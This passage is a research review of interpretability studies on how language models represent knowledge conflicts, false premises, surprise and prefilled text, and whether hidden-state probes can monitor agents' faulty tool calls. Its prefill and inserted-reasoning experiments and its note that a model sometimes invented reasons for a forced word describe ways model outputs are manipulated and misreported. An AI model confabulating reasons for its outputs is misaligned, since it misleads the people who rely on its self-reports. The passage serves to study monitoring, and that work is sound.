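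The right response also depends on the task. If a document says London is the capital of Poland, a model should report that claim when asked to summarize the document, but answer from memory when asked to check it. Sun and colleagues found that conflicts caused errors on both kinds of task. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its belief, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one. When it was supposed to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its belief.

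Jeripity Venkata tested five larger and more recent models, without access to their hidden states. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model followed a false sentence, such as one about who directed a film. The first two rows are based on about 450 questions and the last two on 100.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
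| False sentence, then question | 99.1 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 84.7 | 96.0 |
| Model answers first, then sees the false sentence | 85.1 | 84.0 | 96.0 | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Told to use only the document | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 7.6 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 50.6 | 70.8 |

The instruction had the largest effect for most of the models. Once a model had given its own answer, how well known the fact was also mattered. Llama then followed the false sentence in 84.6% of cases about obscure subjects and 53.8% of cases about famous ones. So a model that follows a false sentence may still have the right answer available, and may be following the prompt's apparent instruction.

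A probe that detected every conflict would respond to both the Poland sentence and the World Cup result. Deciding which source to trust would also require information about how recent and reliable the text is, or a check of the claim elsewhere.

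## Do models represent false premises and logical contradictions?

The hidden states of small open-weight models carry some information about whether a statement makes sense and whether a question's premise is true. When a model accepts a false premise, its hidden states often still contain the right answer. But models frequently answer questions with false premises, or draw conclusions from contradictory ones, without pointing out the problem. Some of this behaviour may occur because the prompts don't ask the models to correct the premises.

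### Four kinds of problem

"Warsaw is the capital of Spain" is false but could have been true, so a model must have learned the fact to reject it. "He is a married bachelor" can't be true, and the meanings of the words are enough to show this.

A set of premises can be inconsistent even if each is plausible. For example, a report might state that every folder in an archive is empty, that "invoices" is a folder in that archive, and that "invoices" contains forty files. A model has to combine all three to find the conflict. A question can also presuppose something false, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" A model can answer with a number without mentioning the error.

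### Falsehood and impossibility

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth*, trained probes on the hidden states of 16 open-weight models to classify statements as true, false or neither. They found that the models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically, rather than as opposite ends of a single direction, and that they also encode a third signal distinct from both. This third signal need not represent impossibility, since a statement can be neither true nor false for other reasons.

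*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) studied impossibility more directly, using events that were probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. For example, someone might cross a river by boat, on stilts, by walking on the surface, or by Tuesday. As Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) explains, the researchers took pairs of sentences from different categories and compared the internal states they produced in models such as GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. This gave a direction for each step along the scale, and the researchers compared these directions with human ratings of the sentences.

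The direction from probable to improbable closely matched how likely people thought an event was. The direction from impossible to inconceivable mainly matched how easy the event was to imagine. But the direction from improbable to impossible correlated with likelihood, ease of imagining, grammaticality, and whether the sentence made sense, so it is hard to tell what it represents.

A model's output probabilities are a poor substitute for these directions. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that models can assign a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "explorer". A brake can't issue a ticket, but the word "brake" is closely related to "car". Under some conditions, every model they tested gave impossible sentences higher probabilities than unlikely ones more than half the time.

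Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, studied contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers. The 85 test sentences formed 17 families, each with a problematic statement, three rewordings of it and a similar statement that made sense. One family paired an object that is both wholly red and not red with an object that is red on one side only.

Lee trained linear probes to separate coherent statements from the rest, using the hidden state just before the model's answer. No family appeared in both the training and test data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is 0.5 for guessing. It rose from 0.50 before the first layer to 0.69 at layer 12 and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the sentences reached at most 0.54.

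The model's answers distinguished less well between the types of statement. When Lee asked it to label each statement as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined, it chose "paradox" for 58 of the 85, including half of the direct contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. Lee suggests that the model represents that something is wrong more readily than what is wrong.

The probe may instead be detecting famous philosophy puzzles. Several of the problematic statements describe one, such as the barber who shaves everyone who doesn't shave himself, or the ship whose planks are all replaced. The ship is not impossible, but it counted as incoherent. A model could represent these statements as philosophy puzzles without representing what they have in common logically. The wording baselines would not detect this, because different puzzles share few words. There were also only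 17 coherent statements, so each additional mistake on them lowers balanced accuracy by about 0.03.

Lee's experiment included no ordinary false statements, so it can't show whether falsehood and impossibility lie along different directions. A direct test would compare statements like "Warsaw is the capital of Spain" with statements like "Warsaw is and is not the capital of Poland" and check whether a probe trained on one kind of error detects the other. The evidence that hidden states separate falsehood from impossibility is suggestive but indirect.

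### Questions that assume something false

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested whether Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, retains the right answer when a prompt contains a false one. They wrote 125 prompts by combining 25 facts with five ways of introducing a falsehood. The model answered 29 prompts incorrectly, but by the paper's measure, its hidden states still contained the true answer in 25 of those cases.

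To measure this, they used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Like the logit lens, it converts a hidden state in the middle of the network into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

score(t) = v_t · h_ℓ, where v_t = J_ℓᵀw_t

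Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, w_t is the list of weights the model uses to score token t at the end, and J_ℓ is a matrix that approximates how a change at layer ℓ affects the final layers. The logit lens leaves out J_ℓ, so it treats every layer as if it were the last.

Davide and Collovà then ranked the tokens by score. They counted the true answer as present if its token was in the top ten in layers 19 to 29 of 32, which gave 25 cases. Counting only the top five gave 20, and the true token ranked first in only 5 cases. The logit lens found 21 of the 25.

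An answer can reach the top ten through its association with the prompt, even if the model has not marked it as correct. "Paris" is closely associated with France, so a prompt about the capital of France might activate it even if the model never compared it with "London". The true token usually entered the top ten very early, at a median of 16% of the way through the network. At about the same depth, the names of competing painters appeared for a question about the Mona Lisa. The lens can therefore show which answers are available, but a high rank is weak evidence that the model has detected an error.

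How the prompt introduced the falsehood made a large difference:

| How the prompt introduced the falsehood | Wrong answers, out of 25 | True answer in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposed it | 18 | 18 |
| Cited an invented source | 3 | 1 |
| Appealed to consensus | 4 | 2 |
| Stated a false premise | 3 | 3 |
| Asked a leading question | 1 | 1 |

Davide and Collovà conclude that the model can correct a falsehood when asked about it but accepts one that is merely presupposed. However, the presupposing prompts also contain a different question. The one about London is a question about its population, while the other prompts are questions about the fact that the falsehood replaced. The table therefore can't separate the effect of presupposing a claim from the effect of changing the question. Stating openly that London is the capital of France and then asking for its population could separate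 them.

### Removing the false answer

In the 25 cases where the true answer was present, Davide and Collovà also removed the part of each hidden state that lay along the false answer's direction (v_t for the false token). The model then gave a correct answer in 11 cases, a partly correct one in 5 and a worse one in 3. Removing a random direction or the true answer's direction corrected no answers, although removing the true answer's direction changed 12 of the outputs.

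The false answer's direction influences what the model writes. But removing it may only stop the model from writing "London", so that it writes the next most probable name instead. In a separate check on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, removing the true answer's direction made the true answer disappear from 99 outputs. The 11 corrections therefore show that the truth was often the next most probable answer, but they don't show that the model had detected a false premise.

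A linear probe gives more direct evidence on that question. Davide and Collovà trained one on 640 prompts about 64 other facts. They paired each false-premise prompt with a true-premise prompt that differed only in a name, so the probe could not rely on the form of the question. On new facts, the probe was 77% accurate at layer 10 but only about 61% accurate in layers 19 to 29. It may partly detect unexpected names, a possibility the next section discusses.

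Removing the probe's direction changed only 3 of the 25 outputs and restored none of the true answers. Davide and Collovà take this as proof that a signal can be readable without controlling what a model writes. The general point is right, but this test is weaker than it looks because they removed the direction in layers 19 to 29, well after the point where the probe worked best. If the signal affects the model's answer, it may already have done so by then.

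### False premises in larger models

Larger models also accept many false assumptions, even when they reason in writing first. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% for the most forceful requests. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on false claims from 68.6% to 73.7%. Some of these failures may come from following instructions, since the most forceful requests ask for one-sided writing. Newer models may do better.

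The researchers also read 240 responses in which two open-weight models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the written reasoning expressed uncertainty, so readers could see it without access to the models' hidden states.

### Logical validity

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, although its premises and conclusion are all true.

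A probe that separates valid arguments from invalid ones may be responding to some irrelevant difference between them. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examines this general problem for probes of concepts. With validity, the most obvious such difference is how believable the conclusions are. If most of the valid arguments in a test have believable conclusions, a probe can score well without representing validity. The test therefore needs valid arguments with absurd conclusions and invalid ones with believable conclusions.

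Plausibility also affects models' answers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) asked ten models to judge whether arguments were valid. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were 81% to 91% accurate when they answered immediately, and all ten models exceeded 89% when they reasoned step by step. The paper's measure of plausibility's influence ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for immediate answers, and from −0.006 to 0.147 with reasoning. A model that does badly on immediate answers may therefore still be able to judge validity when it reasons step by step.

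### Premises that cannot all be true

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested whether models detect inconsistent premises. A typical prompt contains five rules, "if X₀ then X₁" through "if X₄ then X₅", and the premises that X₀ is true and X₂ is false. X₀ and the first two rules imply that X₂ is true, so the prompt contradicts itself. The model must classify X₅ as "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counts as correct. The prompts used random labels for the X's and included irrelevant rules.

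All five small instruction-tuned models scored zero, usually because they followed the chain and answered "True". The two larger ones, with 24 and 27 billion parameters, scored 0.3% and zero. The nine reasoning-tuned models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%, well below the 95% the researchers required for reliability. All seven instruction-tuned models had perfect accuracy on consistent chains of 128 steps, so difficulty with long chains can't explain these scores.

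The instructions might explain part of these results. As Islam and colleagues acknowledge, the prompt never tells the model to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so "True" can be derived. Also, the instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, while most of the reasoning-tuned models could write 6,000 or more, enough to work through the rules and find the conflict.

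Lee's prompt defined its labels, and Gemma 3 4B classified 93% of the problematic statements as something other than coherent. But it also classified most of the coherent statements that way, and contradictions within a single sentence are easier to find than those that require several steps. Adding a sentence to the logic prompts that explains what to do if premises conflict would show how much of the failure comes from the instructions. Islam and colleagues did not record hidden states, so some models may have represented the conflict and answered "True" anyway.

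### Recognising an unanswerable question and declining to answer it

A question can also be unanswerable because it concerns the future, is a matter of opinion or contradicts itself. In a July 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. But the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

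The probe's score may overstate what the model represents. The answerable questions came from existing datasets such as TriviaQA, while researchers had written the unanswerable ones separately, so the probe could have relied on differences in topic or style. The experiment had no text-only baseline to check for this.

The model was no more likely to decline a question that had no answer than one that did. It declined 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions, or 27%. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, since a small model can't correctly answer every trivia question. Its refusals seem to depend on something other than answerability, such as whether it recognises the subject.

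The unanswerable questions that the model answered were slightly further towards the unanswerable end of the scale than those it declined. We would expect the opposite if a stronger signal made the model more likely to decline. One explanation is that the most clearly unanswerable questions are matters of opinion, which a model can reasonably discuss without claiming to settle. The experiment did not use steering, so it can't show whether strengthening the signal would make the model decline more often.

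## Do models represent how surprising their input is?

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, represents how surprising each input token is, and this representation affects its certainty about the next token. The model can also often tell when someone else wrote the beginning of its answer. But these abilities seem to use different mechanisms, so a model might react internally to something unexpected without being able to report it.

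The main evidence comes from experiments published in May 2026, mostly on the chat-trained version of Llama. They also matter for interpreting the earlier results on knowledge conflicts and false premises, because some of the probes used in that work may only have detected unexpected words.

### Surprise and output entropy

When a model reads a token, we can check what probability p it had given that token one step earlier. The token's surprise is

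S = −log p

With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.6 has a surprise of 0.51, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30. Output entropy is the average surprise that the model's own probabilities imply:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), over all possible next tokens w

It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. If the next token is drawn from the model's own probabilities, S equals H on average. The researchers therefore measured how far a token's surprise exceeds this expected value, as a fraction of it:

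relative excess surprise = (S − H)/H

Relative excess surprise separates improbable tokens from unexpected ones. Each character of a random password is improbable, but its relative excess surprise is close to zero because the model's probabilities were already spread widely. If the model assigns almost all of its probability to one file name and a different name appears, the value is very high.

### Grouping hidden states by surprise

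The researchers recorded hidden states from the chat version of Llama and its base model (the version before chat training) as each processed web text, and from the chat version as it processed its own answers. They grouped the states by how surprising the token just read was, then averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve in order of surprise. Seven related quantities, such as the entropy of the next prediction, gave similar curves.

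A curve like this is weak evidence by itself. Rare words tend to be more surprising, so grouping states by surprise partly groups them by how rare the word is.

The directions also changed with the kind of text. On web text, the base and chat versions had similar directions for all but one of the eight quantities, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74. When the chat version processed its own answers, the cosines with the base model's directions were slightly negative for all eight, although most of the curves kept their shape. A surprise detector trained on web text might therefore fail on text the model wrote.

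*In Machina N400* (2025) compared sentences that contain a semantic violation with well-formed ones. In early layers, the hidden states for sentences with violations spread over more directions than those for well-formed sentences, and after about layer 12 they spread over fewer. A word that makes a sentence meaningless is usually also improbable, so this pattern could reflect either the lack of meaning or the improbability.

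### How one token changes the next prediction

The researchers measured how surprise affects output entropy by adding a single token to a fixed context. For each context, they tried 20 tokens, from the model's first choice to much less probable ones, and recorded the new output entropy H′ each time. Within a context, any difference in H′ must come from the added token. The contexts were 20 questions in chat format, measured where the answer begins, and 50 web passages, which they gave to both the chat version and the base model.

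The results roughly followed a linear rule:

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β, where ΔH = H′ − H

The slope a was similar in all three conditions. The constant β was near zero for web text in both models, but strongly negative in chat format.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to "were", 0.3 to "lived" and 0.1 to "built", so H is 0.90. The table applies the rule with invented values: a = 0.3 throughout, β = 0 for web text and β = −0.4 for chat.

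| Added word | Surprise | Relative excess surprise | Change in entropy, web text | Change in entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| were | 0.51 | −0.43 | −13% | −53% |
| lived | 1.20 | 0.34 | +10% | −30% |
| built | 2.30 | 1.56 | +47% | +7% |

On web text, any word more surprising than expected raises the model's uncertainty (entropy), but in chat only a word far more surprising than expected does.

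The rule also implies that when the model picks its own tokens, the first term averages out to zero and entropy changes by a fraction β per token. This can't continue for long in chat, where β = −0.4 would reduce entropy to 8% of its starting value after five tokens. The chat rule therefore probably describes the start of an answer, where the researchers measured it, rather than the whole answer. The overall fit may also look better than it should, because both sides of the rule are divided by H, and contexts with a very small H can produce extreme values on both sides. This problem doesn't arise within a single context, where H is constant.

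Chat models from several families had three to four times lower output entropy when continuing their own answers than when processing text from elsewhere. The researchers call this implicit recognition of the model's own text. That may overstate some of the effect, since a model's own text contains few tokens that surprise it. If less surprising input leads to lower output entropy, entropy would be low even if the model made no judgment about who wrote the text. The researchers suggest a similar feedback loop, in which chat training makes the model more confident about assistant-style text, so less of that text surprises it, which lowers entropy further.

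### Steering the surprise representation

The linear rule relates tokens to predictions, but it doesn't show that the internal representation of surprise has any effect. To test this, the researchers steered the chat version's hidden states towards each group's average:

h_new = h + ½(c_k − c̄)

where c_k is the average state for surprise group k and c̄ is the average over all groups. They did this in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers. Steering towards high surprise raised output entropy and steering towards low surprise lowered it, whether the averages came from the chat version's own answers or from the base model.

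Steering the representation of output entropy had almost no effect. The researchers pushed the hidden states towards groups with entropies from 0 to 0.93, but the model's output entropy moved by only 0.04 in chat and 0.06 on web text. The hidden states therefore contain a readable estimate of how uncertain the next prediction will be, but changing that estimate barely changes the actual uncertainty. The two tests were not perfectly matched, because the entropy test covered only layers 4 to 20 and used a stronger push.

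The steering result is good evidence that something encoded in the surprise directions affects the model's certainty, but it is less clear whether that is surprise or word rarity. Testing words that are rare but easy to predict, such as an unusual surname the text has already repeated several times, could distinguish the two.

The experiments also don't show how surprise raises entropy. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes one possible mechanism in GPT-2 Small, a neuron that spreads the output probabilities more widely. This makes the model's correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Surprising input might activate similar neurons in Llama.

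Models can also represent whether a task is going better or worse than expected. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports neurons that become more active when a model makes unexpected progress on a mathematics problem. In one solution that began correctly, their activity fell when the model made an error between the 300th and 400th tokens. Such a signal could change after a setback even if every token was easy to predict, and it could stay the same after a strange token that didn't affect the model's progress.

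### Noticing that someone else began the answer

Users and developers can sometimes prefill a model's answer, meaning they write the first words and let the model continue. The May 2026 experiments used prefills to test whether Llama plans a topic in advance and whether it can report when it has departed from its plan.

The researchers wrote eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other named it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). Both models answered each open prompt 50 times. In every subject, the chat version repeated its most common topic more often than the base model did.

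They then began the answer with words such as "Haggis is". In the chat version, output entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open prompt than after the request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern. The researchers conclude that the chat version settles on a topic before it starts to write, and that starting the answer on a different topic disrupts this plan. Entropy might also be higher because an open prompt leaves more freedom in what to write after the first words, although the base model's results don't show this effect.

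In the next experiment, the researchers told the chat version that there was a 50% chance they had written the start of its answer. It had to finish the answer, look for signs of prefilling and give a verdict. Short prefills reliably led to a verdict of "prefilled" in five of the eight subjects.

To find out what this verdict depends on, the researchers used a form of activation patching. They replaced the stored information that attention reads from the user's prompt with that from the other prompt in the pair:

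- **Creating a false report.** The model answered the open question freely, perhaps about pizza, and correctly said that nobody had prefilled its answer. With the information from the haggis prompt in place, it said that someone had. This worked in all eight subjects if the researchers could choose when to make the swap, but in only five when they made it at the first token of the answer.
- **Suppressing a correct report.** The model answered the open question after a prefill about haggis. With the haggis prompt's information in place, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four of the five subjects tested, and to 0.16 in the fifth.

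The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it began checking for prefilling. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with the stored information only when it has to determine whether the answer was prefilled.

The researchers describe the stored information as the model's intention, but it also contains the question. After the first swap, an answer about pizza no longer fits the apparent request to describe haggis, and the model could detect this mismatch without any record of a plan. The original prefills are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to the open question. But "Haggis is" may be an unusual way to begin such an answer, and the model may have detected that.

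Lindsey avoided this problem with Claude Opus 4.1 by not altering the question. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked afterwards, the model usually said that the word was an accident. Lindsey then added the activity pattern for "bread" to the hidden states at the earlier sentence. The model called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Adding a random word's pattern, or adding the "bread" pattern after the forced answer, did not have the same effect.

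This is better evidence that a model can consult its earlier internal activity to judge whether it meant to say something. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. The model's ability to report concepts inserted into its hidden states peaked later, about two thirds of the way through, so Lindsey suggests that the two rely on different mechanisms.

### Whether the report depends on surprise

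A prefill raises Llama's output entropy and also leads it to report a prefill, so it would be natural to assume that the report comes from the surprise representation. The researchers tested this by splitting the effect of the swap into two parts. At each layer, they computed what the attention step produced with the original prompt information and with the replacement. They then divided the difference d between the two results:

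d = Pd + (d − Pd)

Pd is the part of d along the directions found for surprise and entropy, and d − Pd is the rest. Adding only Pd did not change the verdict, while adding only d − Pd changed it as much as the full swap did.

The timing of the swap supports the same conclusion. Making the swap after the answer did not change the hidden states that the model had computed while processing the prefill. Any surprise recorded in those states was still present, but the model stopped reporting the prefill.

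This is fairly strong evidence that the verdict can change without any change in the surprise representation. Surprise could still contribute to a report. To rule that out, one would have to steer the surprise representation and check whether the verdict stays the same. The result also covers only the surprise directions the researchers had found.

One possible explanation is that a model can put only some of its internal activity into words. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the finding by Gurnee and colleagues that reportable representations occupy a limited part of a model's activity, in a band of intermediate layers. If the surprise representation lies outside that part, it could affect predictions without the model being able to report it. The May 2026 experiments did not check this.

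### Reacting and reporting in other models

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation in the behaviour of larger models, without access to their hidden states. They asked models everyday questions, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the option the model normally rejects. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual answer and whether, when asked, it said that someone else had written the text.

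When the inserted text was part of the reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it in 35% of cases, and it never flagged its own unaltered text. It returned to its usual answer in 49% of cases. It both identified the text and returned to its usual answer in about 24%, compared with the 17% we would expect if the two were unrelated, so they are connected but far from identical. In 25% of cases, it returned to its usual answer without identifying the inserted text. It may not have noticed anything internally in these cases, because a model that usually favours indie games may return to them regardless of who wrote the earlier text.

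The two responses also depended on different features of the inserted text. Rewriting the reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to identify it, but had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their usual answer, which depended mainly on which option the text supported. A stronger prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate to 95%. But when Wang and colleagues simply asked 14 models to continue altered conversations, the models almost never mentioned the alterations, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

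Reports about authorship may still be related to surprise in some settings. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, a companion paper to the May 2026 experiments, gave Llama 3.1 70B one-sentence news summaries that the same model had written in the role of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model, in its normal assistant role, had to say whether it had written each one. For each character, G. computed

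entropy gap = H(as assistant) − H(as the character)

where each H is the model's average output entropy while processing the character's summaries in that role. The larger the gap, the less often the model claimed to have written the text (r = −0.81).

This correlation could arise even if the model doesn't use entropy to judge whether it wrote a text, since a pirate's vocabulary is both hard for the assistant to predict and obviously out of character. The model also denied writing famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it predicts with very low entropy, so predictability alone can't explain its answers. G. suggests that the model compares how well different characters would predict the text, but has not identified a mechanism that does this.

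Training also affects what models report about authorship. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight models whether people or AI systems had written a set of German texts. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, and so did classifiers that counted short word sequences. The models themselves did not, and they often rated the human texts as more likely to come from an AI. Assistant training made their answers worse on average. Laubrock also asked whether negated statements were true. Several base models answered wrongly, even though probes could read the truth almost perfectly, and assistant training corrected those answers. Training can therefore change what a model reports without a matching change in what its hidden states contain.

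### From chat answers to tool results

The May 2026 experiments used short, simple prompts and did not include agents. An agent's context alternates between its own text and the results of its tools. This probably matters, because the surprise directions and the constant β both differed between the model's own answers and outside text. The researchers don't know how the directions or β behave when the two kinds of text alternate every few lines.

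Wang and colleagues tested whether models could recognize their own work in agent transcripts, and the results depended heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.5 could often distinguish its own work from another model's in software tasks but was near chance on chat transcripts, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Hidden formatting tags in some transcripts also affected the answers, so part of the apparent ability was an artifact of how the researchers had stored the text.

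The surprise representation could also miss a moved folder. If yesterday's listing is no longer in the agent's context, the model may assign a fairly high probability to an empty result, so there would be little surprise to represent.

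## Can failing agent actions be detected from hidden states?

Probes can often distinguish faulty tool calls from correct ones, with AUROCs mostly above 0.8 in open-weight models. Before a web agent wrote anything, one probe predicted that the agent would try to use a page element that didn't exist. But probes may succeed partly by detecting tasks on which errors are common. Researchers have also made little progress in explaining how the faulty actions arise.

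### What changes when a model acts

An agent chooses an action, receives the result, adds both to its context and chooses again, whereas a model answering a quiz question reads one prompt and writes one reply. The agent's hidden state before its tenth command therefore reflects nine earlier commands and their results, and much of that text comes from websites and programs.

Errors can also surface long after they occur. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that mixed up three regions, X, Y and Z, in its first step, passed the mistake to a Python tool, and gave a wrong final answer. The Python call may have been reasonable given the mistaken definitions, so a detector that looked only at that call could have found nothing wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measured the delay in failed runs from Who&When, a collection of failures by multi-agent systems.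 The first symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps after the error, with a mean of 17.9 and a maximum of 126.

### Faulty tool calls

Most experiments avoid this complication by studying one call at a time. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters 750 requests each from a standard test of tool use. They sorted the errors into six types. The table gives an invented example of each type and its share of all calls by one of the models, Qwen3-8B. In the examples, a weather tool needs a city and a whole number of days, and a user asks about the next three days in Oslo.

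| Error | Example | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Asks for 7 days | 5.5% |
| Wrong type | Gives the days as the word "three" | 4.1% |
| Unnecessary call | Checks the weather when the user says thanks | 0.9% |
| Invented tool or argument | Adds a "country" argument that the tool lacks | 0.4% |
| Missing argument | Leaves out the city | 0.1% |
| Syntax error | Omits a closing bracket | 0.1% |

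Ordinary software can catch most of these types by comparing the call with the tool's specification. It can't easily catch a plausible wrong value or an unnecessary call, so a probe would be most useful for those.

The researchers left out models that got about a fifth or more of the calls wrong. For the others, they trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of each call, at every fifth layer. For most models, the probes had AUROCs above 0.80 at most layers and did best in the middle and later layers. AUROCs were about 0.06 higher for the four models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion.

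The baseline was perplexity, e raised to the average surprise of the call's tokens, which is high when the model is unsure what to write. Its mean AUROC was 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the largest. The probes' lead over perplexity was about 0.12 smaller for the largest models and might shrink further in still larger ones.

These are pooled comparisons, and the requests differed greatly in difficulty. Qwen3-8B got about 96% of the calls to Python functions right, but only 60% of the Java calls and 62% of the JavaScript calls. A detector that flagged every Java and JavaScript call would catch 59 of its 84 errors and wrongly flag 91 of its 666 correct calls, which gives

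AUROC = ½ + ½(59/84 − 91/666) ≈ 0.78

The same rule gives 0.77 for Llama 3.3 70B, so a probe could score close to 0.80 just by recognising the programming language. Each test set was also small, with about 25 errors for a model like Qwen3-8B, so the score for a single model could easily be off by 0.05.

A further experiment suggests that the programming language isn't the whole explanation. Yeats and colleagues collected about 35,000 requests from another dataset, Glaive, and converted them all to Python format. For five models with about 8 billion parameters, probes reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98, even when the only errors were wrong values. But probes trained on wrong values in one dataset reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the other, so much of what they learned was specific to the dataset.

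### Errors unlike those in training

Developers can't collect examples of every error in advance. To test whether probes generalise to new kinds of error, Yeats and colleagues trained them on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors and tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong types, then swapped the two groups. AUROCs exceeded 0.75 for many models in both directions and were 0.05 to 0.1 higher for the largest models. The researchers conclude that probes detect a general representation of whether a call is correct.

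That may be partly true, but a probe that detected Java would also pass this test if both groups of errors were more common in Java calls. Training and testing on Python calls alone would remove that shortcut.

Even a probe with a good AUROC may raise too many false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 90% of errors, probes in the later layers wrongly flagged about 34% of correct calls for the largest models and 50% to 60% for the smaller ones. If 10 of every 100 calls are wrong, a probe on one of the largest models would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 31 of the 90 correct ones.

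Comparing several samples may work better where the extra computation is affordable. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained classifiers on the last layer of three models and reported accuracies of 73% to 86%. Checking whether three sampled calls agreed was about 94% accurate. For the Qwen model, the classifier's 74% was lower than the 83% it would have scored by never raising an alarm. Nor should developers assume that probes trained on ordinary tool errors stay reliable when tool outputs are hostile, since simple uncertainty scores often did as well or better, as Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) found in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*

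The unnecessary calls also raise the question of whether a model's hidden states show that it needs a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) had six models attempt tasks without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed. Probes on the hidden state before the model wrote anything predicted this with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. These probes are in effect predicting from the end of a question whether the model will get it wrong, so task difficulty may again account for much of the score. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that a probe can also detect whether the model is about to call a tool, across most layers and token positions. A monitor could combine the two probes to flag calls that the model is about to make but doesn't seem to need.

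None of these experiments compared correct and wrong calls for the same request. Such a comparison can change the results drastically. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) used early hidden states to predict whether whole coding runs would fail. Among runs of the same task, the average AUROC was only about 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

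### A web agent that invents page elements

The most detailed study of an agent's hidden states concerns an error that is easy to define. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites, with up to ten actions per task. At each step, the prompt contained a summary of the page, a list of the available actions, and an instruction to choose one of them. The researchers counted an action as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list. Across 300 episodes, 32.6% of the 2,071 actions were hallucinated.

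In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a site that sells used cars. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't among the available actions, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link. In many of the errors, the model similarly tried to use something called "Search", "Find" or "Explore" that would have suited the task but didn't exist on the page. The logit lens showed these words becoming the most probable in layers 21 to 27 of 28. At layer 24, the top word was often the Chinese for "search", which suggests that the model selected the concept of searching before the English word.

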